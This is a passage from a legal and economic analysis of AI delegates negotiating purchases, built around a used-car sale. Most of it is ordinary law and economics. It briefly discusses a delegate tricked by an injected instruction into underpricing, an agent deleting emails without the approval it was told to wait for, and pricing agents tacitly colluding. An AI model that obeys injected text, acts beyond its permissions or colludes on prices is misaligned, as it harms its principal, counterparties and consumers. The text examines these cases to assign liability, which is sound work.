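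If the law treats a delegate as a tool, an acceptance from the seller's delegate is the seller's own acceptance. The seller can't object that the software exceeded its authority, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant, but under hacking law rather than contract law.

DeMott suggests that courts could still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority to hold people to what their software does. The outcome would then depend on what the buyer had reason to believe. A listing that states "the owner must approve any sale" would protect the seller, since a buyer who had read it couldn't treat the delegate's agreement as final. Courts would probably reach the same result under ordinary contract law.

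Mik thinks the borrowing may be unnecessary, because the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. Mik also doubts that the borrowing would work when customers don't see the software as separate from its owner. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. This doubt is weaker for a private sale, where a buyer messaged by "Sam's AI assistant" knows that Sam is someone else.

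Applying more of agency law to AI delegates could hurt principals. The law normally treats a principal as knowing whatever the agent knows that matters to the agent's work. If the seller's delegate had come across a recall notice for the car's airbags, the seller might be treated as having known about the fault and hidden it. Mik objects that this doctrine suits human memories, and that it is difficult to extract what a model has absorbed in training. If the notice appeared in the delegate's log, however, it would be much easier to prove that the delegate had come across it.

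PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that Delaware has proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents. A buyer who contracted with such an entity instead of its owner would want to know whether the entity had enough money to pay a claim.

### Statutes on automated contracts

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review, though its official comments describe such a program as a tool. Section 14, which appears in Minnesota's law as *Automated Transactions*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a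 person can also form a contract, and in both cases other law determines the terms.

UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their behaviour. Under section 9, a message counts as a person's if it was that person's act, and the comments extend this to what the person's program does.

Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a human buyer types $15,300 instead of $13,500, and the seller's delegate accepts without giving the buyer a chance to correct it. The buyer can cancel if they report the error promptly, return anything they received, and haven't benefited from it. The section doesn't give this right to a principal whose own delegate made the mistake.

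The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also covers New York. It bars courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so courts have to use other law to decide.

The United Nations' Electronic Communications Convention (2005) has similar rules for contracts between parties in different countries. Article 12 protects contracts that software makes without human review, and Article 14 lets a person withdraw a typing error, much as UETA does. The convention was in force in 18 countries by mid-2024. It excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary person buying a car.

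The most detailed text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and later published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a court cannot reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 covers who is responsible for an automated system's action. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it.

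The guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the car, these point to the seller rather than the provider, even though the provider runs the software. The seller can't disown the act merely because it was unexpected.

Countries can add an exception, Article 8, which stops the other side from relying on a system's action if two conditions hold:

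1. The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that this party didn't expect it.

The exception in Article 8 covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, as well as strange output from a system working as designed. The second condition protects a buyer who simply got a good price. UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because existing law may already deal with unexpected output, and a special rule could interfere with that law.

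A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer template that should help Commonwealth countries adopt the UN model law. Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that Russia's economy ministry proposed rules in November for deals made by AI agents and plans to introduce them under an experimental legal regime.

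### Terms that businesses can agree in advance

Firms that trade regularly can set their own rules by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that two firms can put in a contract or that a marketplace can impose on its users. The European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes improvements to European law, is developing the terms with UNCITRAL but has not yet approved the draft.

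Under the basic term, each firm bears the legal effects of what its system does. The firms can choose an exception for "unexpected outcomes", and its scope depends on how that phrase is defined. Suppose a dealer's delegate sells a car to another dealer for $11,000. The seller had set a floor of $12,000, but the contract between the two firms allows their delegates to agree on any price above $10,000.

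| How the contract defines an unexpected outcome | Is the $11,000 sale unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Outside the limits in the contract | No |
| Not reasonable for the parties to expect | Depends on the usual price of such a car |
| Outside the limits the user set for its system | Yes |

The last definition gives the selling dealer the most protection, but it makes deals less reliable for the buying dealer, who can't see the floor.

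The draft also has several options for what happens next. In one, the selling dealer has to ask the other firm to release it from the deal. In another, the dealer can get out of the deal only by giving prompt notice. A third lets the dealer choose whether to accept the deal, so it could keep accidental deals that favor it and reject costly ones.

### Mistake and *Quoine v B2C2*

Without such terms, a principal who wants to undo a deal may have to rely on the law of mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that a contract is void in Singapore if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. In the leading case, six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers at S$66 each, when the real price was S$3,854.

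In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied this law to a deal between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with software that set its own prices. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when the program detected too few other orders.

In April 2017 an oversight at the exchange Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices, and most orders disappeared. Its software then calculated that some customers no longer had enough collateral for their loans and automatically bought ether for them. The best price available was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

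Four of the five judges sided with B2C2. They found that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. They also considered what B2C2 knew. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that they assessed this by what the programmer knew, because such a program generally does only what its programmer set it to do.

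WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* sets out the test. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the offer, and that he had acted to take advantage of the mistake. The judges considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Boonen had meant the fallback to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and the defence failed.

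Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, disagreed. He believed the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let the reversal stand.

The majority's approach is difficult to apply to language models because nobody at a provider chooses how a delegate will respond to a particular offer for a car, whereas Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoin. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count when such a system makes the contract and no person is involved at the time.

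The principal is the best candidate, because the mandate shows what the principal was trying to do. A buyer who tells a delegate to "find listings with a missing zero and accept before the owner notices" plainly means to profit from mistakes, unlike one who asks for "a good car under $14,000". But if the second buyer's delegate logs that a price "looks like a typo" and accepts anyway, agency law might treat the buyer as knowing this, while a court that saw the delegate as a tool might not.

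A test like Mance's, or the second condition of Article 8, avoids the problem because it depends on what a reasonable person would have realised. Such a test suits language models better, but buyers would be less certain of keeping a genuine bargain.

American courts are sometimes more lenient toward the mistaken party. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper had mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's highest court let the dealer cancel the sale, even though the buyer hadn't known about the error, because enforcing the price would have been unconscionable. A seller who lets an unreliable delegate close deals alone may have a weaker case, since a court could decide the seller had accepted the risk of mistakes.

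### Three car sales that go wrong

In the first version of the sale, the delegate ignores its $12,000 floor and sells to an innocent buyer for $11,000. In the second, it accepts $11,000 because of an injected instruction. In the third, it writes $1,300 instead of $13,000, and the buyer recognises the error but accepts immediately.

| Rule | Below the floor | Injected instruction | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
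| UETA and E-SIGN | Valid, with no special way out | Valid if the acceptance still counts as the seller's act | Valid in form, but state law on mistake applies |
| Apparent authority | Seller must sell, unless the buyer knew of the limit | Seller must sell, unless the buyer knew of the trick | Seller can refuse |
| UNCITRAL's Model Law with Article 8 | Seller must sell, unless the price should have warned the buyer | Seller can refuse if the buyer knew or should have known | Seller can refuse |
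| *Quoine* | Seller must sell | Mistake helps only if someone on the buyer's side knew | Seller can refuse if someone on the buyer's side knew |

In the first version, the seller will probably have to honour the deal. A price of $11,000 is low for this car, but private sellers in a hurry accept such prices, so a buyer wouldn't necessarily suspect a problem. If the seller refused to hand over the car and the buyer then paid $14,000 for the similar one across town, the seller might owe the $3,000 difference. Honouring the deal costs only $1,000 compared with the dealer's offer. The seller's best argument would be that the buyer knew the owner had to approve the sale. A signed payment mandate might help a buyer's principal make a similar argument to a shop, but only if the shop could see the limit.

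In the second version, the outcome depends on who planted the instruction. If the buyer did, the seller can also rely on the law of fraud, provided the seller has kept the message. A court is unlikely to let the buyer benefit from the trick, even if the buyer argues that nobody was deceived because only software read the message.

The answer is less certain if a stranger planted the instruction, without the buyer's knowledge, on a price-guide website that the delegate consulted. If the stranger had broken into the seller's account and sent the acceptance, the seller could argue that it wasn't the seller's act, but here the seller's own delegate sent it. Article 8 wouldn't help against an innocent buyer unless the price should have been a warning, and the tool view also points towards holding the seller to the deal. Whether the seller could recover the loss from the provider is a separate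 question.

In the third version, the seller should be able to get out of the contract if a human buyer noticed the error. If the buyer's delegate accepted while the buyer was asleep, *Quoine* could make that much harder, because the buyer did not know about the error and had not planned to exploit errors. Under Article 8, the seller would probably still get out of the contract, because $1,300 is obviously the wrong price for such a car.

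### Consumers' rights to cancel

A consumer who buys from a business may not need to prove a mistake to cancel the purchase. If a delegate orders a car online from a dealer in the EU, the buyer can normally withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The buyer may have to pay for the return and for any loss in value from driving the car more than a brief check requires. The right to withdraw doesn't cover purchases from private sellers, goods made to order, or hotel bookings for particular dates.

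US law gives buyers no general right to cancel online purchases. The federal cooling-off rule mainly covers sales at a buyer's home or at temporary locations. Since October 2026, California has let buyers return most used cars to a dealer within three days, for a fee.

Consumers don't have to read a contract's terms to be bound by them. American courts usually ask whether a website gave reasonably clear notice of its terms and whether the user showed agreement, for example by clicking a button. If a delegate clicks "I agree", a court that sees the delegate as a tool will probably treat the click as the user's. It is less clear whether notice shown only to the delegate counts as notice to the user. Someone who sends a delegate shopping, knowing that shops have terms, would struggle to claim ignorance of ordinary terms but could more easily challenge a hidden subscription.

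EU law also protects consumers from unfair standard terms, whether or not anyone read them. The protection applies to terms that the parties haven't individually negotiated. If a buyer's delegate haggled over the warranty, the dealer could therefore argue that the buyer has lost this protection for the warranty clause.

In 2025 the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner call them much broader than UNCITRAL's Model Law, because they cover the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier as well as the deals the assistant makes. The rules are a template for legislation, so consumers can't yet rely on them in court.

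The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would place binding duties on businesses that supply consumers with software able to make contracts. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under Article 26, consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. They could change this choice at any time. If the provider was paid to propose a deal or had another conflict of interest, the delegate would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm any contracts. The article does not cover financial services.

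The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU could still change it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cases.

The proposal's introductory text confirms that people who use a delegate keep their consumer rights. These rights matter most for people who give their delegate full autonomy. When a consumer has to confirm a contract, the delegate must first present the key information about it. A consumer who has turned off confirmation may see that information only after the purchase, when the right to withdraw could be the only easy way to end the contract.

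## Assigning responsibility when a deal goes wrong

If the delegate sells the car for $11,000 despite its $12,000 floor and the contract stands, the $1,000 loss stays with the seller unless someone else has a legal duty to pay. There are several candidates:

| Who | Why they might have to pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Seller (principal) | Must honour the deal, and may answer for what the delegate told the buyer | None, so the seller pays by default |
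| Provider | Broke a promise about its service, advertised it falsely or built it carelessly | Its terms of service |
| Firm that deployed the delegate | Set it up badly or gave it wrong information | Its own terms, or a dispute with the provider over whose fault it was |
| Marketplace | Broke its own rules, such as by closing a sale without the owner's confirmation | It rarely promises anyone a good price |
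| Payment company | Paid out more than the user had authorised | A bad price isn't an unauthorised payment |
| Buyer (counterparty) | Committed fraud, such as planting an instruction | The seller has to find the buyer and prove it |

The provider and the deploying firm are often the same company, as with Muse. They are separate companies when a dealer rents a model from a provider and uses it to answer customers.

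A human broker could also be liable, because the owner can claim the loss from a broker who ignores a limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) notes that a counterparty who loses money because an agent lacked authority can sue the agent too. An AI delegate has no money, so neither the owner nor the counterparty can recover their losses this way unless a company accepts liability in the broker's place.

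### When a business's chatbot misleads a customer

The clearest rulings so far concern businesses whose own chatbots misled customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and claimed on time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

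Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

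Moffatt's loss was purely financial, like the loss from a bad bargain. Courts in common-law countries are often reluctant to award damages for such losses when they result from carelessness alone, but careless statements are an exception. A car buyer could make the same argument if a dealer's sales agent wrongly said the car had new brakes. Other courts don't have to follow the small-claims ruling in Moffatt's case. The ruling also doesn't settle whether clear contract terms would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its terms but never submitted them as evidence.

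A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since reached a similar result. It held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading statements to consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong.

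In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a different kind of claim against an AI provider. A user named Liang had asked the provider's AI about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang challenged the answer, the AI promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, and that they don't treat an AI's promise as the provider's own intention.

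The rulings are compatible because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, while the Chinese provider had no connection with the university and hadn't offered to pay anyone. A seller's suit against a provider over a botched car sale falls between these two cases, since the provider has no stake in the car but did offer to help sell it.

Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports a case closer to the car example. A dealer withdrew its chatbot's buy-back offer because the offer was too good. A customer in that position could use Moffatt's argument only if they had lost money by relying on the offer, perhaps by turning away another buyer. If the customer had already accepted the offer, they could instead argue that the dealer had broken a contract.

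### Suing the provider

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A seller whose delegate lied about the brakes therefore can't use that defence. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

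The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. Developers are liable for defects even if nobody proves they were careless, and their contracts can't exclude this liability. The revised rules will apply to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

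But the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its introductory text excludes purely financial loss, so someone whose delegate sold a car too cheaply can't claim compensation under it, though national contract law still applies.

The directive could help users whose delegates destroy their files. Stanford HAI describes a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted emails even though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. A European who lost personal emails to a faulty commercial agent might have a claim, unless they could restore the emails for free. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially.

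When an AI delegate makes a bad bargain, the user's main claim is often under a contract that the provider wrote. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $1,000 loss. Consumer law sometimes overrides these limits, particularly in Europe, but a user may have to go to court to find out whether it does.

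### Disputing the payment

A buyer who paid by card may be able to ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Riedl and Desai suggest that banks can often reverse a payment when a principal believes the delegate exceeded its authority, but in practice the grounds are narrower. Visa has long sorted disputes into fraud, authorisation errors, processing errors and consumer complaints, such as goods that never arrived, and none of these categories covers paying too much.

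American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But it defines unauthorised use as use by a person without actual, implied or apparent authority, and someone who gave a delegate their card will struggle to argue that the delegate had no authority. It is also unclear how a rule about a "person" applies to software.

Suppose a buyer authorises a delegate to spend up to $400 on winter tyres:

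| What goes wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The tyres never arrive | An ordinary dispute, which the buyer should win |
| The shop sends a different size from the one ordered | The same |
| The delegate orders the wrong size | The buyer probably has to rely on the right to return them |
| The delegate pays $450 | A signed $400 limit is good evidence against a payment company that should have checked it |
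| The delegate pays $380 when another shop charges $320 | No grounds for a dispute |

Someone who pays a private seller in cash or by bank transfer usually can't get a chargeback at all.

### Should providers owe a duty of loyalty?

The existing remedies work poorly when the provider has a deal with a seller, because a user who gets an acceptable price may never learn about a cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who chose the more expensive offer because of such a deal would breach the duty of loyalty, which providers generally don't accept in their consumer terms.

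In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) propose that AI systems should put their users' interests first, avoid conflicts of interest where possible and clearly disclose the rest. They suggest that providers earn money from people's use of the assistant, such as through subscriptions, rather than from its recommendations. Legislators could require loyalty, regulators could treat hidden conflicts as deceptive, or courts could read a duty of loyalty into contracts.

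*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns fiduciary duty into a procedure for designers and auditors. Before judging whether a system is loyal and careful, they must identify the setting it works in, its principals and what is in those people's interests. For a private car sale, the mandate contains most of this information.

Scholars disagree about whether providers already owe this duty. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers take it on by designing assistants that invite people to rely on them, and that the law typically recognises such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them. By this argument, the developer of an assistant that someone has used for months would owe the duty, but the developer of a tool used once to sell a car might not. Stanford HAI doubts that American courts would impose the duty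 without legislation, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent, and users don't control the company behind their delegate.

Stanford HAI wants Congress to start with sectors such as finance and healthcare, so rules for car sales might come later. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. The draft would forbid agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user. Consumer Reports has published a standard for AI financial products that includes a duty of loyalty and a right to override the AI's actions, but it is not law.

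One objection is that providers who give up commissions have to find the money elsewhere, and Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that loyal assistants might go mainly to people who can pay. But a duty that only required providers to disclose commissions and offer the cheaper product would still allow delegates that are free to use.

Loyalty is also hard to define. At a discussion described in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, participants disagreed about whether agents should merely avoid harming consumers or actively advance their interests. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if a company can't make its agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. That asks too much, since nobody can fully specify a lawyer's loyalty either. Benthall and Shekman argue more convincingly that broad duties become more specific over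 time. Trustees' duty of care, for instance, now includes detailed standards for prudent investing. Regulators could enforce a ban on secret commissions today, but they would find it much harder to enforce a duty to get the best price.

A loyal delegate might also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an assistant delays an official's flight because its user has double-booked dinner. They suggest that assistants should always give other people's interests some minimum weight.

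Stanford HAI points out that even a clear duty would be hard to enforce through private lawsuits, because users can't see the steering and each loses little. If 100,000 people each overpaid by $25, they would lose $2.5 million in total, but hardly anyone would sue. Stanford HAI therefore also wants companies to report incidents to the FTC.

### Finding the fault in a record

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal also accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare because Air Canada offered no evidence of a different one. A delegate can record far more than this automatically, but the provider usually holds the record and may be the defendant. The seller should therefore be able to download a copy during the negotiation. A usable record contains:

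- every version of the mandate, and when each reached the delegate
- every message and offer from both sides
- each request for approval exactly as the seller saw it, with the seller's answer
- the version of the model, the provider's standing rules and any software checks
- any payment the provider receives from the other side.

The record should also identify who was acting. Stanford HAI notes that agents currently tend to log in with their user's own details, so the other side sees only the user and can't tell which company's agent it dealt with.

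Suppose the dealer raises its offer to $12,800, but the delegate later sells the car for $12,300. The seller wants the $500 difference from the provider, which replies that the seller approved the sale. The record shows what happened:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9:05 a.m. | The seller raises the floor from $12,000 to $12,800, creating version 2 of the mandate. The app displays "Saved, effective now" |
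| 2:20 p.m. | The buyer offers $12,300 |
| 2:21 p.m. | The delegate, still using version 1, writes: "$12,300 offered, within your limits. Approve?" |
| 2:25 p.m. | The seller taps "Approve" |
| 2:26 p.m. | The price check uses the old $12,000 floor and lets the sale through |

The buyer did nothing wrong, and the model followed the mandate it had. The fault lies in the provider's software, which reported to the seller that the new floor was in force but never passed it to the delegate or the price check. An investigator can confirm this by rerunning the check with version 2, which should block the sale.

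The seller's approval is the provider's best defence. That defence might succeed if the record showed only "Approved, 2:25 p.m.", but the full message shows that the seller approved the price after receiving false information about the limits. A court might still reduce the award because the seller could have noticed that $12,300 was less than $12,800. If the seller uses a free service with a valid $100 cap on liability, the seller would recover only $100 of the $500 loss, even after a complete win.

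### Losses with no single author

People sometimes lose money even when every record is in order. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that nobody authorises the prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of agents' bargains, even though people authorise their own agents' individual bargains.

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software to price the same out-of-print biology book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other charged about 1.2706 times the first one's price. Neither rule was absurd alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% each time both sellers updated. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds of updates. The biologist Michael Eisen eventually saw the book listed for $23,698,655.93.

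Few people would pay that, but a smaller rise could go unnoticed. Baronchelli cites simulations in which pricing programs, including some built on language models, learned to keep prices high without communicating. If dealers' agents did this and added $300 to every car, each buyer's record would show that the buyer was willing and the delegate stayed within its limit. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, so buyers might have no one to sue.

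Baronchelli asks whether people harmed in this way can reach "someone with the authority to put it right". In some markets they can. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, the exchanges cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices. But Quoine lost in court after it reversed trades that its own terms described as irreversible.

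A marketplace for delegates should state in advance when it may pause trading or cancel deals, and who decides. The power to cancel has to be narrow, or a seller who regretted a fair sale could use it to back out.

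## Judging the effect on markets: transaction costs and efficiency

Delegates could change markets even if no deal ever went wrong. They might make people better off overall, or mostly move money from people with weak delegates to people with strong ones. If a better delegate raises the price of the car from $13,000 to $13,300, it only moves $300 from the buyer to the seller. If the delegate finds a buyer for a car that would otherwise have gone unsold, or adds the winter tyres to the deal, the total surplus grows and the market becomes more efficient.

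### What it costs to make a deal

In a 1937 essay, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could in principle organise all production through contracts with one another. He answered that using a market has costs. *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (Coase, 1988), which reprints that essay and a related one from 1960, lists the work involved: finding someone to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. A firm does a job itself when that costs less than arranging it through the market, so lower transaction costs could lead firms to buy in more of what they now do themselves.

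Transaction costs also prevent small deals. Suppose bargaining over a second-hand item takes $40 of the buyer's and seller's combined time, while two delegates could do it for $0.50 of computing.

| Item | Surplus before bargaining costs | Left if people bargain | Left if delegates bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter tyres | $300 | $260 | $299.50 |
| Bookcase | $30 | No deal | $29.50 |
| Desk lamp | $15 | No deal | $14.50 |
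| Paperback | $2 | No deal | $1.50 |
| Total | | $260 | $345 |

The total rises by $85, of which $39.50 comes from selling the tyres with less effort and $45.50 from deals that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make.

But cheap bargaining also encourages haggling that creates no value. A customer wouldn't spend $40 worth of time to get $10 off a phone bill, but would send a delegate for $0.50. The customer ends up $9.50 better off and the phone company $10 worse off, so together they have lost $0.50.

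### The Coasean Singularity

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that delegates will transform markets in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They argue that transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, and that AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply. Delegates would take over some work from brokers and from people who now search for themselves. They would also do jobs that nobody would otherwise attempt, such as asking thirty tradesmen about a small repair.

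A delegate can also bargain for longer, because it uses computing rather than a person's time. Shahidi and colleagues imagine delegates negotiating with many landlords at once for summer 2027 rentals, starting in January 2026. A delegate that knows its principal's phone use could also pick the right contract, which would hurt companies that profit when customers choose the wrong one. Companies would then have more reason to compete on what customers want.

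The most ambitious part of the argument is that delegates could make new kinds of markets possible. Economists have long known good methods for matching workers with employers, but these require each person to rank a great many options, which few people would do. A delegate could work out the ranking from a conversation. That may take better delegates than today's, since a short chat conveyed people's taste in books only imperfectly in Project Swap.

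In their chapter, Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect as a question for measurement and warn that agents could end up producing "merely rent-redistributive outcomes". The internet mostly didn't make sellers charge the same price for the same thing, though many economists expected it to. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because a buyer who finds exactly the right car is less willing to switch to a cheaper one. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare. One of the chapter's five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a commercial interest in how outside delegates shop, though the chapter states that its views are not Amazon's.

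### A limit that cheap bargaining can't remove

Even free bargaining would leave some worthwhile deals undone. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for one buyer and one seller who each know their own price limit but not the other's. If the possible limits overlap, so that nobody can be sure a deal is worthwhile, no bargaining rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. The proof assumes that the two limits are independent, that both sides take part voluntarily and that no outsider adds money.

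Their main example has both limits equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *g* be the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's. If a deal happens whenever the gap is at least *m*, the average gain per negotiation, counting failed ones as zero, is

∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = m to g = 1

With *m* = 0, every worthwhile deal happens and the average gain is 1/6. The best feasible rules have *m* = 1/4 and give an average gain of 9/64.

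For the car, suppose each limit could be anywhere from $11,000 to $15,000.

| How the two sides trade | Average gain | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal happens | $667 | 100% |
| Best possible bargaining rules | $563 | 84% |
| One fixed price of $13,000 | $500 | 75% |

The figure for a fixed price comes from Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*.

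A simple game achieves the 84%. Each side names a price without seeing the other's, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Neither side names its true limit. A seller who would accept as little as $12,000 does best to ask $12,667, and a buyer who would pay up to $14,000 does best to offer $13,333, so they trade at $13,000. But a buyer with a limit of $12,800 would offer only $12,533, which is less than the seller asks, so they don't trade and the $800 surplus is lost.

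Telling people to be honest isn't enough, because exaggerating a little improves the price of nearly every deal and loses only the deals that were barely worth making. One way to remove the temptation is to pay the seller the buyer's reported limit and charge the buyer the seller's. Neither person's report then affects their own price, so neither gains by lying. But if the buyer's limit is $14,000 and the seller's is $12,000, someone has to supply the missing $2,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cheaper scheme exists in their example. An outsider would have to put in an average of $667 per negotiation, which equals the entire average gain from the deals. Without that money, the rules have to discourage exaggeration by letting some deals with small gains fail.

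This holds however many messages the two sides exchange and however clever they are, so delegates face the same problem if each is loyal to its principal and the limits stay private.

The limit can be avoided in some cases. If the seller can show the dealer's signed offer, the $12,000 is no longer private. If everyone knows that sellers of this model always accept $12,000 and buyers always pay at least $13,000, any price in between will work. Kang and Vondrák explain that with many buyers and sellers, the losses vanish even under a fixed price. A delegate may therefore improve efficiency more by finding extra buyers than by haggling longer with one.

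### Where language models create and lose value

Liang and Xu, cited earlier on loss-making deals and uneven splits, also compared delegates with a theoretical benchmark. In their game, a seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The benchmark is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, the buyer and seller always reach a deal, since a suitable order always benefits both, and they take 1.25 rounds on average.

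The delegates agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. Of the missing 4.6 percentage points, 2.9 came from poor terms (such as ordering too few goods), 1.1 from failed deals and 0.6 from deals that lost money for one side. In most of the loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than the goods could be expected to bring in.

Delay looks far more expensive. The delegates took an average of 2.98 rounds, and when Liang and Xu reduced each side's profit for every extra round, the share of the surplus the delegates captured fell to 66%, compared with 96% for the benchmark. They describe this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because a round between two delegates takes seconds. The penalty for each round would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer.

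Better models created more value up to a point. The weakest tier captured 91.0% of the possible surplus and the strongest 98.9%. But when GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other, their combined surplus was about the same as when each negotiated with a copy of itself, so the stronger model's larger share came out of the weaker model's. Upgrading a poor delegate may therefore create value, but a firm that upgrades a competent one may mostly take money from its suppliers.

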